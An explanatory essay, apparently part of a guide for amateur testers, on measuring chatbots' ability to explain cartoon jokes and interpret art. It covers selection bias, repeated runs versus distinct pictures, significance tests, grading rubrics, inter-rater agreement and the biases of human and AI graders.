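A screenshot of a success is weaker evidence of a chatbot's ability if it was chosen from several tries. Suppose a reader wonders whether the chatbot succeeds 90 percent of the time or 30 percent. If the screenshot shows the only try, a success is three times as likely at the higher rate ($0.9/0.3$). If it shows the best of five, a success is only 1.2 times as likely, because even at the lower rate the chatbot would succeed at least once in five tries about 83 percent of the time.

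Screenshots of failures have the same problem. A chatbot that succeeds 90 percent of the time has an 88 percent chance of failing at least once in 20 tries. The selection can also be unintentional. If 10,000 people each try a joke once on a chatbot that fails once in a hundred runs, about 100 of them will have a failure to post, and the others will have little reason to post anything. A feed can therefore be full of ridiculous answers even if the chatbot is usually right.

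Retrying helps more on some tasks than others. *On the Wings of Imagination* (2026) tested several methods of getting models to write funny meme captions. One common method, putting a few examples in the prompt, had a success rate of 66.7 percent with one try and 91.7 percent with five.

Repeating a question helps less when a model makes a systematic error. In *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025), two models from early 2025, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 3.7, answered an average of 17.9 percent of a set of image questions correctly. If they had had the same chance on every question, at least one of five runs would have been right for 63 percent of them. The actual figure was 26.6 percent, because the models usually repeated the same wrong answer. Someone who wanted a success to post would have done better to try other pictures than to press "regenerate", so a reader needs to know how many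 pictures the poster tried as well as how many runs.

The remedy is to fix the number of runs in advance and publish all the results. "The chatbot explained the joke in three of five runs" is only slightly longer than "The chatbot explained the joke", and it lets readers judge the limits of the evidence.

### Why a run is not another picture

Suppose a tester shows a chatbot 12 cartoons five times each. It explains six of them every time and never explains the other six. That makes 30 successes in 60 answers, or 50 percent. If the tester treats the 60 answers as independent, the standard error is

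$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{60}} \approx 0.065.$$

But the repeated runs added nothing, because the first run on each cartoon already predicted the other four. The tester really has 12 results, six successes and six failures. Using the spread between the 12 cartoons, with the usual correction for a small sample, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{12 \times 0.5^2}{11} \times \frac{1}{12}} \approx 0.15.$$

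This is more than twice as large. With so few cartoons, an exact confidence interval is safer than a standard error. For six out of 12, the 95 percent interval runs from 21 to 79 percent.

Most real tests are somewhere between this example and one in which every run is a fresh coin toss. Miller splits the uncertainty into two parts. If a test has $N$ pictures with $K$ runs each, the variance of the average score (the square of its standard error) is

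$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{1}{N}\left(V_{\text{pictures}} + \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right).$$

$V_{\text{pictures}}$ measures how much the chatbot's success rate varies between pictures, and $V_{\text{runs}}$ measures how much its results vary between runs on the same picture. More runs per picture shrink only the term containing $V_{\text{runs}}$. In the example with 12 cartoons, $V_{\text{runs}}$ is zero. If the chatbot instead had a 50 percent chance of success on every run with every cartoon, $V_{\text{pictures}}$ would be zero and the smaller figure of 0.065 would be correct.

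Miller also works out a middle case, in which the pictures are spread evenly from very easy to very hard. Two runs reduce the variance by a third compared with one, and four runs reduce it by half. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two thirds.

Published studies sometimes count repeated runs on the same picture as if each were a different picture. De Araujo and colleagues calculated that they needed 384 answers for a margin of error of 5 points, and got them by running 64 images six times each. They report ChatGPT's accuracy as 56.5 percent, with a range of 51.5 to 61.4. If they had counted only 64 answers, the margin would have been about 12 points. The right margin is probably between 5 and 12 points. They did allow for the repeats in a separate comparison of the chatbots, which found no real difference in accuracy.

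Pictures can be related too. Three versions of the tennis court, with a bishop, a knight and a rook, are closer to one picture than to three, because a chatbot that can explain one can probably explain them all. Rewordings of one question are related in the same way. Miller found that allowing for such groups tripled the standard error on a reading test with many questions about each passage. The simplest solution is to average the results within each group and count the group once.

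### Pictures chosen by hand

The formula assumes that the tester drew the pictures at random from a larger collection, which is rarely true of an informal test. A tester who picks 12 favourite cartoons has probably picked clever or famous ones, and a chatbot may do better or worse on these than on ordinary cartoons. Neither standard error accounts for this difference, however many runs the tester makes.

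In the Stuttgart study of paintings, Padó and Thomas asked each model every question once about each work, using the model's default settings, so some of the odd answers could have been due to chance. Repeating the questions would have shown which ones. But Padó and Thomas had chosen works with fairly clear emotions, so repetition would not have shown how the models handle paintings in general.

A stable ranking can be misleading for the same reason. *VMMU* (2025), a benchmark of Vietnamese exam questions with images, tested five models five times on the same 210 questions, and their ranking did not change. This shows that random variation between runs did not decide the ranking, but different questions might have changed it. The second and third models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were only about four points apart, and the choice of questions could easily produce a gap of that size.

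Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an extreme example. Two models that always give the same answer to the same question take a test of 100 true-or-false questions. One gets 50 right and the other 52, and a rerun would give the same scores. But each model's score would typically vary by about five with another set of questions, so the result doesn't show that one model is better. Wang adds that this variation doesn't matter if the tester cares only about the questions on the test. Someone who only wants to know whether a chatbot can explain the cartoons in one book can test it on all of them.

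To generalize beyond the pictures tested, the tester has to choose them at random. For example, the tester could list every cartoon that a magazine published last month and pick 20 by lot. For home-made cartoons, the tester could write down 40 ideas, select 20 with a random number generator, and draw those. The result then applies to the magazine's cartoons from that month, or to the tester's own ideas, and applying it more widely is a matter of judgment. If the tester replaces a picture because the chatbot's answer was boring, the sample is no longer random.

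### Comparing two chatbots

The fairest way to compare two chatbots on the same pictures is picture by picture. Suppose chatbot A does better on five of 12 pictures, chatbot B does better on one, and they tie on the other six. A's lead could easily be luck. By the sign test, which ignores ties, two equally good chatbots would split the remaining six pictures at least this unevenly about 22% of the time.

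The test ignores ties, because they don't favour either chatbot. If the two were equally good, each of the other six pictures would be like a coin toss. The chance of a result at least as lopsided as five to one, in either direction, is

$$2 \times \frac{\binom{6}{0} + \binom{6}{1}}{2^6} = \frac{14}{64} \approx 0.22.$$

Two equally good chatbots would produce a result at least as lopsided as five to one more than one time in five. Researchers usually want this probability to be below 0.05. Six wins and no losses would be enough (0.03), as would eight wins and one loss (0.04), but seven wins and one loss would not (0.07). A result of five to one doesn't show that the chatbots are equally good either, because the test was too small to tell.

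When each chatbot sees a picture several times, the tester should still count at most one win per picture, given to the chatbot with more successes. Counting every run as a separate win would repeat the mistake of treating 60 answers as 60 pictures.

Comparing two chatbots picture by picture is usually more sensitive than comparing their overall scores, because both tend to do badly on the same pictures. This comparison cancels out the shared difficulty, and the remaining variation is often mostly luck in the runs, which the tester can reduce by repeating them. In Wang's example, a coding test of 164 questions, two models' overall scores had to differ by about 11 points before the difference was unlikely to be chance. Comparing the models question by question lowered this threshold to 8 points, and averaging over many runs as well lowered it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data come from tests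 with right-or-wrong answers, mostly in coding and mathematics, so the gain may differ for cartoons.

### Dividing a small budget

If a tester has plenty of pictures and time for 60 answers, it is best to use 60 different pictures once each. The table shows the standard error for four ways of dividing the answers among pictures, assuming an overall success rate of 50 percent. The "steady chatbot" has a kappa of 0.78, like GPT-5.4 in the path-following test, and the "unsteady chatbot" is Miller's middle case.

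| Pictures × runs | Steady chatbot | Unsteady chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 5 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| 20 × 3 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 30 × 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 60 × 1 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

More pictures help in both cases. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out that, when the total number of answers is fixed, adding items reduces the uncertainty from differences between items but doesn't change the noise from the runs.

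Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, reached a similar conclusion with MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions. Differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the variance. The best plan was to use every available question before trying other wordings of the prompt. Dividing the budget this way roughly halved the error. A tester who has run out of pictures could likewise use some of the remaining runs on a second neutral wording, to check whether the result depends on the first wording.

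However, home-made pictures take much longer than runs. Drawing a cartoon and its control and writing down the expected answer might take 20 minutes, while running and grading it takes two. The most efficient number of runs per picture is then

$$K \approx \sqrt{\frac{\text{time per picture}}{\text{time per run}} \times \frac{V_{\text{runs}}}{V_{\text{pictures}}}}.$$

This gives about 1.7 runs per picture for the steady chatbot and about 4.5 for the unsteady one. The exact number hardly affects the standard error. With four hours and the steady chatbot, the standard error is 0.151 for 11 pictures with one run each, 0.149 for 10 pictures with two runs, and 0.160 for 8 pictures with five runs. Two runs are still worth doing, because you can't tell from a single run whether the chatbot's answer to a picture is stable.

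After running everything twice, the tester can use any remaining time to repeat the items on which the answers differ. Jo and Wilson propose a formal version, in which each question gets extra runs in proportion to how much its results varied in a first round. For a home test, three more runs of every picture on which the first two disagreed are enough. This makes the chatbot look slightly more consistent than it is. If the chatbot explains a picture 90 percent of the time, the procedure will give an average of about 94 percent, because testing stops after two early successes. The tester should also work out a success rate for each picture before averaging the rates, so that a picture with five runs doesn't count more than one with two.

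## Grading open-ended answers

To calculate success rates and confidence intervals, testers must first tell a pass from a fail, and with free text this is often the hardest step. Suppose a tester shows a chatbot the seal cartoon, in which a postman delivers an envelope and a seal with its flipper in a plaster cast. The caption reads "The letter arrived with its seal broken". The chatbot answers that the humour comes from a clever double meaning, which the picture takes literally. The tester may well pass this answer, although it never mentions a seal and would fit almost any pun.

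### How a grader who knows the answer goes wrong

The tester knows the joke and so reads it into the answer. Narad, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Which LLMs Get the Joke?*, measured a similar error in an AI grader. Their benchmark, HumorBench, gives models written descriptions of about 300 cartoons and lists one to three elements that a correct explanation of each must contain. GPT-4o checked the explanations against these lists, and the team compared 300 of its verdicts with those of human experts. When the experts said an element was missing, GPT-4o marked it as present about 15 percent of the time. A human tester may make this mistake more or less often, but also grades already knowing the correct answer.

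A simple check is to give the explanation to someone who hasn't seen the cartoon and ask them what the joke is. If they can't say, the explanation probably doesn't contain it.

Length and fluency can also mislead a grader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, including the wrong ones. Most of these people presumably didn't know the right answers, so the effect may be weaker for a tester who does. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue, reports that human judges had a 12.9 percent bias towards longer responses, though some of those responses may have been better.

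Knowing which model wrote an answer can affect how people grade it, too. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) had 162 people work with one of six models on three tasks. Each person first read a page that described the model correctly, or as a stronger or weaker model from the same company. Before starting the tasks, people who expected a stronger model than they got rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7, and those who expected a weaker one rated it at 4.79. The gap narrowed as people used the model but did not close, although the quality of the finished work depended only on the real model. People rated the model as a whole, so these ratings don't show how much a name would change the grade of a single answer.

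In *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) showed 556 people pairs of passages, one from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* and one by GPT-4, and asked which better matched a given style. People chose GPT-4's passage 55.3 percent of the time without labels, 47.8 percent with correct labels and 61.5 percent with swapped labels. The texts were the same each time, so the labels alone account for the 13.7-point difference between the last two figures. The labels "ChatGPT" and "Gemini" might matter less than "human" and "AI", but a tester who compares a chatbot's explanation with a friend's faces the same bias between human and AI.

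Finally, graders can change their standards as they read more answers. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Its nine participants graded a model's attempts to pick out names and other entities from tweets. Two of them at first failed any answer that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more answers, they wanted to pass those in which most of the entities were proper nouns. One of the two also twice gave a bad grade to an answer that didn't seem bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

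Drift isn't always a mistake. As one participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) also found that people changed their criteria after reading outputs, and asks whether they were improving the criteria or just reacting to those particular outputs. When a tester compares two chatbots, the one whose answers come first may set the standard for the other. The tester can avoid this by trying the criteria on a few practice answers and then finalizing them. If the criteria still have to change later, the tester should regrade everything.

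### A rubric for the seal joke

A rubric is a list, written before grading, of what an answer must contain to pass. For the seal cartoon, it could have three criteria:

1. The answer names the injured seal as the thing that doesn't belong in an ordinary delivery.
2. It gives both senses of "seal", the animal and the closure of an envelope.
3. It invents nothing, either in the picture or in the wordplay.

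The table applies these to three invented answers.

| Answer | Names the seal | Both senses | Invents nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The postman has brought a letter and a seal with its flipper in a cast. A broken seal normally means that someone has opened the envelope, but here the animal is the one that is broken." | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "The cartoon plays on a double meaning in its caption. We expect an ordinary remark about the post, and the picture takes it in a delightfully literal way." | No | No | Yes |
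| "The pun is on 'seal', the animal and the wax on an envelope. The seal has hurt its flipper, and it looks guilty because it has chewed the letter open." | Yes | Yes | No |

Only the first answer passes, because a pass requires all three criteria. If the tester gave a point for each criterion instead, the vague second answer would earn one for inventing nothing, simply because it says almost nothing. The third answer explains the pun but invents the guilty look and the chewed letter. Because the second and third answers fail for different reasons, the tester should publish the result for each criterion as well as the verdict.

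Loakman, Thorne and Lin (2025), in *Comparing Apples to Oranges*, made a similar distinction when they graded 4,800 explanations of written jokes, scoring accuracy and completeness separately from 0 to 5. An explanation that correctly identified the pun word but left out its meanings could get 5 for accuracy and about 2 for completeness. The eight models generally scored lower on completeness, so they omitted information more than they invented it. HumorBench checks only whether the required elements are present, and would give full marks to the answer about the chewed letter.

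Each criterion should cover one fact that a reader can check. Narad and colleagues began with 655 criteria and had GPT-4o grade sample explanations against each one ten times. They rewrote or dropped those on which its verdicts often conflicted, and kept 499. A hobbyist can do this on a small scale by asking a friend to grade the practice answers and rewording any criterion on which they disagree.

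The friend can also help with blind grading, in which the grader doesn't know which model wrote each answer. The friend copies the answers into one file, removes model names and typical opening phrases, numbers the answers at random and keeps the key until the grader has finished. The grader still needs the pictures to check whether an answer describes things that aren't there. Grading all the answers to one picture together means that any drift in the grader's standards affects both chatbots equally. The friend can include a few answers twice to see whether the grader gives both copies the same verdict.

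### How much two graders agree

Suppose two people use a rubric to grade 40 answers independently.

| | Second grader passes | Second grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First grader passes** | 24 | 5 |
| **First grader fails** | 5 | 6 |

They agree on 30 of the 40 answers, or 75 percent, but some of this agreement would happen by chance. Each grader passed 29 answers, or 72.5 percent. If they had handed out passes at random at that rate, they would have agreed about 60 percent of the time:

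$$p_e = 0.725^2 + 0.275^2 \approx 0.601$$

Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining possible agreement that they achieved. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.75 - 0.601}{1 - 0.601} \approx 0.37.$$

If the graders had agreed on 15 passes and 15 fails and disagreed on the other ten, with each grader passing five of them, raw agreement would still be 75 percent, but kappa would be 0.50. Graders are less likely to agree by chance when passes and fails are equally common.

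A kappa of 0.37 counts as "fair" on a common scale, but with only 40 answers the approximate 95 percent interval is wide, from 0.04 to 0.71. The graders can report that both passed 24 answers, that at least one passed 34, and that kappa was about 0.37. They shouldn't rely on the verdict on any single answer, or claim that one chatbot is better because it got two more passes. The graders' identical pass rates of 72.5 percent don't show that their grading is reliable, because they passed different sets of answers.

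If the graders then discuss the ten disputed answers and agree on a verdict for each, they should still report the kappa from before the discussion. The two Stuttgart researchers who graded interpretations of paintings published only their consensus, so readers can't tell how often they first disagreed.

Published studies also often rely on one grader. One member of Loakman's team graded all 4,800 explanations in about 40 hours, or 30 seconds each. Two outside graders then rated 320 of them and agreed with the main grader on pass or fail 80.5 percent of the time. For the original scores from 0 to 5, Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.57 for accuracy and 0.55 for completeness. That level of agreement is good enough to show broad differences between models, but not to settle whether a particular explanation deserved a 3 or a 4.

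A tester should calculate agreement separately for each criterion, because low agreement can have different causes. If graders disagree about whether an answer mentions the seal, the rubric is unclear or somebody read carelessly. If they disagree about whether an interpretation of a painting is deep, as the experts in the study by Yu and colleagues often did, they may both have good reasons.

### When several readings are defensible

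A rubric for the seal joke can require one explanation, but a film still or a painting may have several good ones. *MUSEBENCH* (Fan, Seo and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that allows for this. Its 4,016 questions cover film, visual art, stage performance and games, and come from video essays in which critics explain artistic choices. Each question has four to eight options. For 1,794 of the questions, two to four options are correct, and the model isn't told how many.

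One example question is about the intentions behind the look of a hotel in a film. The benchmark accepts both the answer that the symmetry presents the hotel as an ordered world of ritual and the answer that the stylised colours distance the film from realism.

Suppose that A, C and F are the correct options out of seven, and a model chooses A, C and D. Exact-set scoring gives it nothing. Scoring by partial overlap uses precision, the share of the chosen options that are correct, and recall, the share of the correct options that the model chose. Both are two thirds here, and so is F1, which combines them:

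$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Partial credit can reward a model that hasn't interpreted anything. A model that chooses all seven options has a recall of 100 percent, a precision of 43 percent and an F1 of 60 percent. Something similar happened on the questions about games. LongVU, an open video model, found 91.65 percent of the correct options and had an F1 of 67.64 percent, but chose the exact set only 1.72 percent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower F1, 59.59 percent, but chose the exact set 18.36 percent of the time. In free text, a chatbot can get partial credit the same way by listing every possible meaning of a painting.

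The best of the 34 model versions, Gemini 3.8 Flash, answered 64.62 percent of the questions fully correctly when it received the video and sound. Experts scored 87.18 percent, but there were only two of them, and each covered two of the four art forms. On a random sample of 500 questions, two people without training in the arts scored 54.6 and 42.8 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 49.2 and the experts 85.4. The best model therefore seems to be between an untrained viewer and an expert.

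Even experts sometimes disagree on the full set of good readings. In a separate check of 320 questions, two experts chose the same answer on 86.88 percent of questions with one correct option (a kappa of 0.79), but chose the same set on only 68.75 percent of questions with several correct options. After a third expert reviewed the disagreements, Fan and colleagues changed 17 of the 320 official answers. Some of the answers that exact-set scoring marks wrong may therefore be defensible.

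Fixed options make grading quick and repeatable. Graders can't read meaning into a vague answer or reward a long one, and guessing is easy to correct for. For questions with one correct option out of $K$, Fan and colleagues give 1 point for a right answer and $-1/(K-1)$ for a wrong one, so random guessing averages zero.

Multiple-choice options reveal possible readings, so the model only has to recognise a good one. It can't offer a reading that the question's author missed, such as Gemini's "soup-er bowl" explanation of the bowling soup. Some models also favour options in certain positions. On questions with at least five options, 28 models chose the first option 30.9 percent of the time, although it was correct only 15.9 percent of the time.

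Free text suits a home test better, because the tester usually wants to know whether the chatbot can come up with an interpretation unaided. The tester can list two or three acceptable readings in advance and pass an answer that gives one of them and ties it to something visible. If a chatbot offers a good reading that isn't on the list, a second person who doesn't know which chatbot wrote it can decide whether the picture supports it. If it does, the tester adds the reading to the list and regrades every answer to that picture. Asking for the single best-supported reading stops a chatbot from listing every possible one.

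### AI models as graders

An AI model can grade hundreds of answers in minutes, but whether its verdicts match people's depends on what it is judging. They match fairly well when the model judges whether an explanation covers the joke. GPT-4o agreed with the experts on 92 percent of the HumorBench verdicts. In the study by Loakman and colleagues, an open model, Qwen2.5-72B, agreed with the main grader almost as well as the two outside graders did, with an alpha of 0.57 for accuracy and 0.52 for completeness.

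An accurate grader can still distort the scores. GPT-4o wrongly accepted 15 percent of the missing elements and wrongly rejected 6.5 percent of the present ones. Because the first rate is higher, Narad and colleagues conclude that HumorBench scores are an upper bound on what the models can do. At these rates, that holds only for models that include fewer than about 69 percent of the elements. A model that included 90 percent would score about 86 percent, because it would lose more through wrong rejections than it gained through wrong acceptances.

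AI models agree with people much less about what is funny. In *HumorGen* (2026), three people compared 60 pairs of jokes and agreed on only 31.7 percent of them. An AI judge matched the human consensus on 58.3 percent, which the paper calls well above chance. But if the judge had to pick a winner each time, random guessing would do at least as well about 12 percent of the time. *Assessing the Capabilities of LLMs in Humor* (2025) tested models on Oogiri, a Japanese game of witty replies to a prompt. The models' ratings agreed only weakly with people's and were too high for replies unrelated to the prompt. The models also rated AI-written replies about as highly as the best human ones, while people rated them below the middling human ones.

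For art, two AI graders may disagree. When Yu and colleagues compared eight models as judges of art critiques, the average score ranged from 3.42 out of 5 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.52 for GPT-4o. Agreement between Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 on 150 critiques was −0.50, on a scale where 1 is perfect. They attribute this to judges using the scale differently. However, a constant difference in strictness can't make this measure negative, so the two judges must also have tended to rank the critiques in opposite orders, which averaging their scores would hide.

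They therefore used Claude Opus 4.5 alone and adjusted its scores to fit those of human experts. On 155 new critiques, the adjustment reduced the average error only from 0.454 to 0.446 points. An error of that size is reasonable for comparing groups of critiques, but it is large given that the average scores of the 15 models being graded spanned only 1.26 points.

AI graders share several human biases, sometimes in a stronger form. In *MTalk-Bench*, their bias towards longer responses was 17.3 percent, compared with 12.9 percent for people. When Haverals and Martin swapped the labels in their study, the choices of 13 AI models moved by 34.3 points, compared with 13.7 for people. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) found that false model names on 30 blog posts shifted votes for the best post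 by up to 50 points, but shifted ratings of specific qualities, such as coherence, by at most 12. The study is small, but it suggests that rating separate criteria is less prone to this bias than giving an overall verdict.

Models also tend to prefer their own answers. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that this bias, which extends to answers from related models, remained after allowing for length. Hiding the models' names doesn't remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight AI judges ranked answers to 200 medical questions, and their preference for their own models was slightly weaker when they could see the names. The judges were probably responding to style. A person who uses one chatbot every day might also recognise its style, so blind grading reduces this bias in human graders but may not remove it.

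An AI grader may not follow the rubric it is given. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the criteria for 1,000 health conversations and left the answers unchanged, which should have reversed the verdicts. The verdicts reversed in only 16.8 percent of cases with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2 percent with answers from the model LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, and some may have been faulty, but that is unlikely to explain such low figures.

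The three answers about the seal are a quick test of an AI grader. If the grader accepts the vague answer, the tester shouldn't use it for the rest. If it grades all three correctly, the tester can compare its verdicts with a person's on 20 or 30 real answers and report the kappa. The grader should come from a different company than the chatbots under test. A person should also check the answers for invented details, such as the seal chewing the letter, because a grader that receives only text can't compare them with the image.

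### Judging by taste

A critic could object that a checklist leaves out what matters most. Two explanations of a joke can both identify the two meanings of "seal", even if one is witty and the other reads like a dictionary. Similarly, only one of two interpretations that fit a painting may make the viewer want to look again. People value these differences, so the checklist measures only part of what makes an answer good.

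The objection is right about what a rubric leaves out, but it doesn't justify replacing the rubric with an overall impression. Whether an answer invents a guilty look is a question of fact. A tester can grade the facts first, then choose their favorite among the answers that pass.

Testers can grade answers by their own taste if they claim only to report their own preferences. This is reasonable for someone choosing a chatbot to talk to about films, since people want different things from an answer. The grade becomes misleading when the tester presents it as a measure of the chatbot's ability or of what other people would think. Blind grading still helps, because a tester who knows which chatbot wrote an answer may let their opinion of the brand affect the grade.

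The label should say who judged, what they knew and what they were judging. For two chatbots and 12 cartoons, it might read:

Both chatbots passed the rubric on all 12 cartoons. The tester, who drew the cartoons, then compared the explanations without knowing which chatbot had written them, and preferred chatbot A's on nine. This result reflects one person's preference for short, dry explanations.

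If the tester had no real preference between the chatbots, the choices would still split nine to three or more unevenly about 15 percent of the time. The label should therefore give the count, even for a matter of taste.
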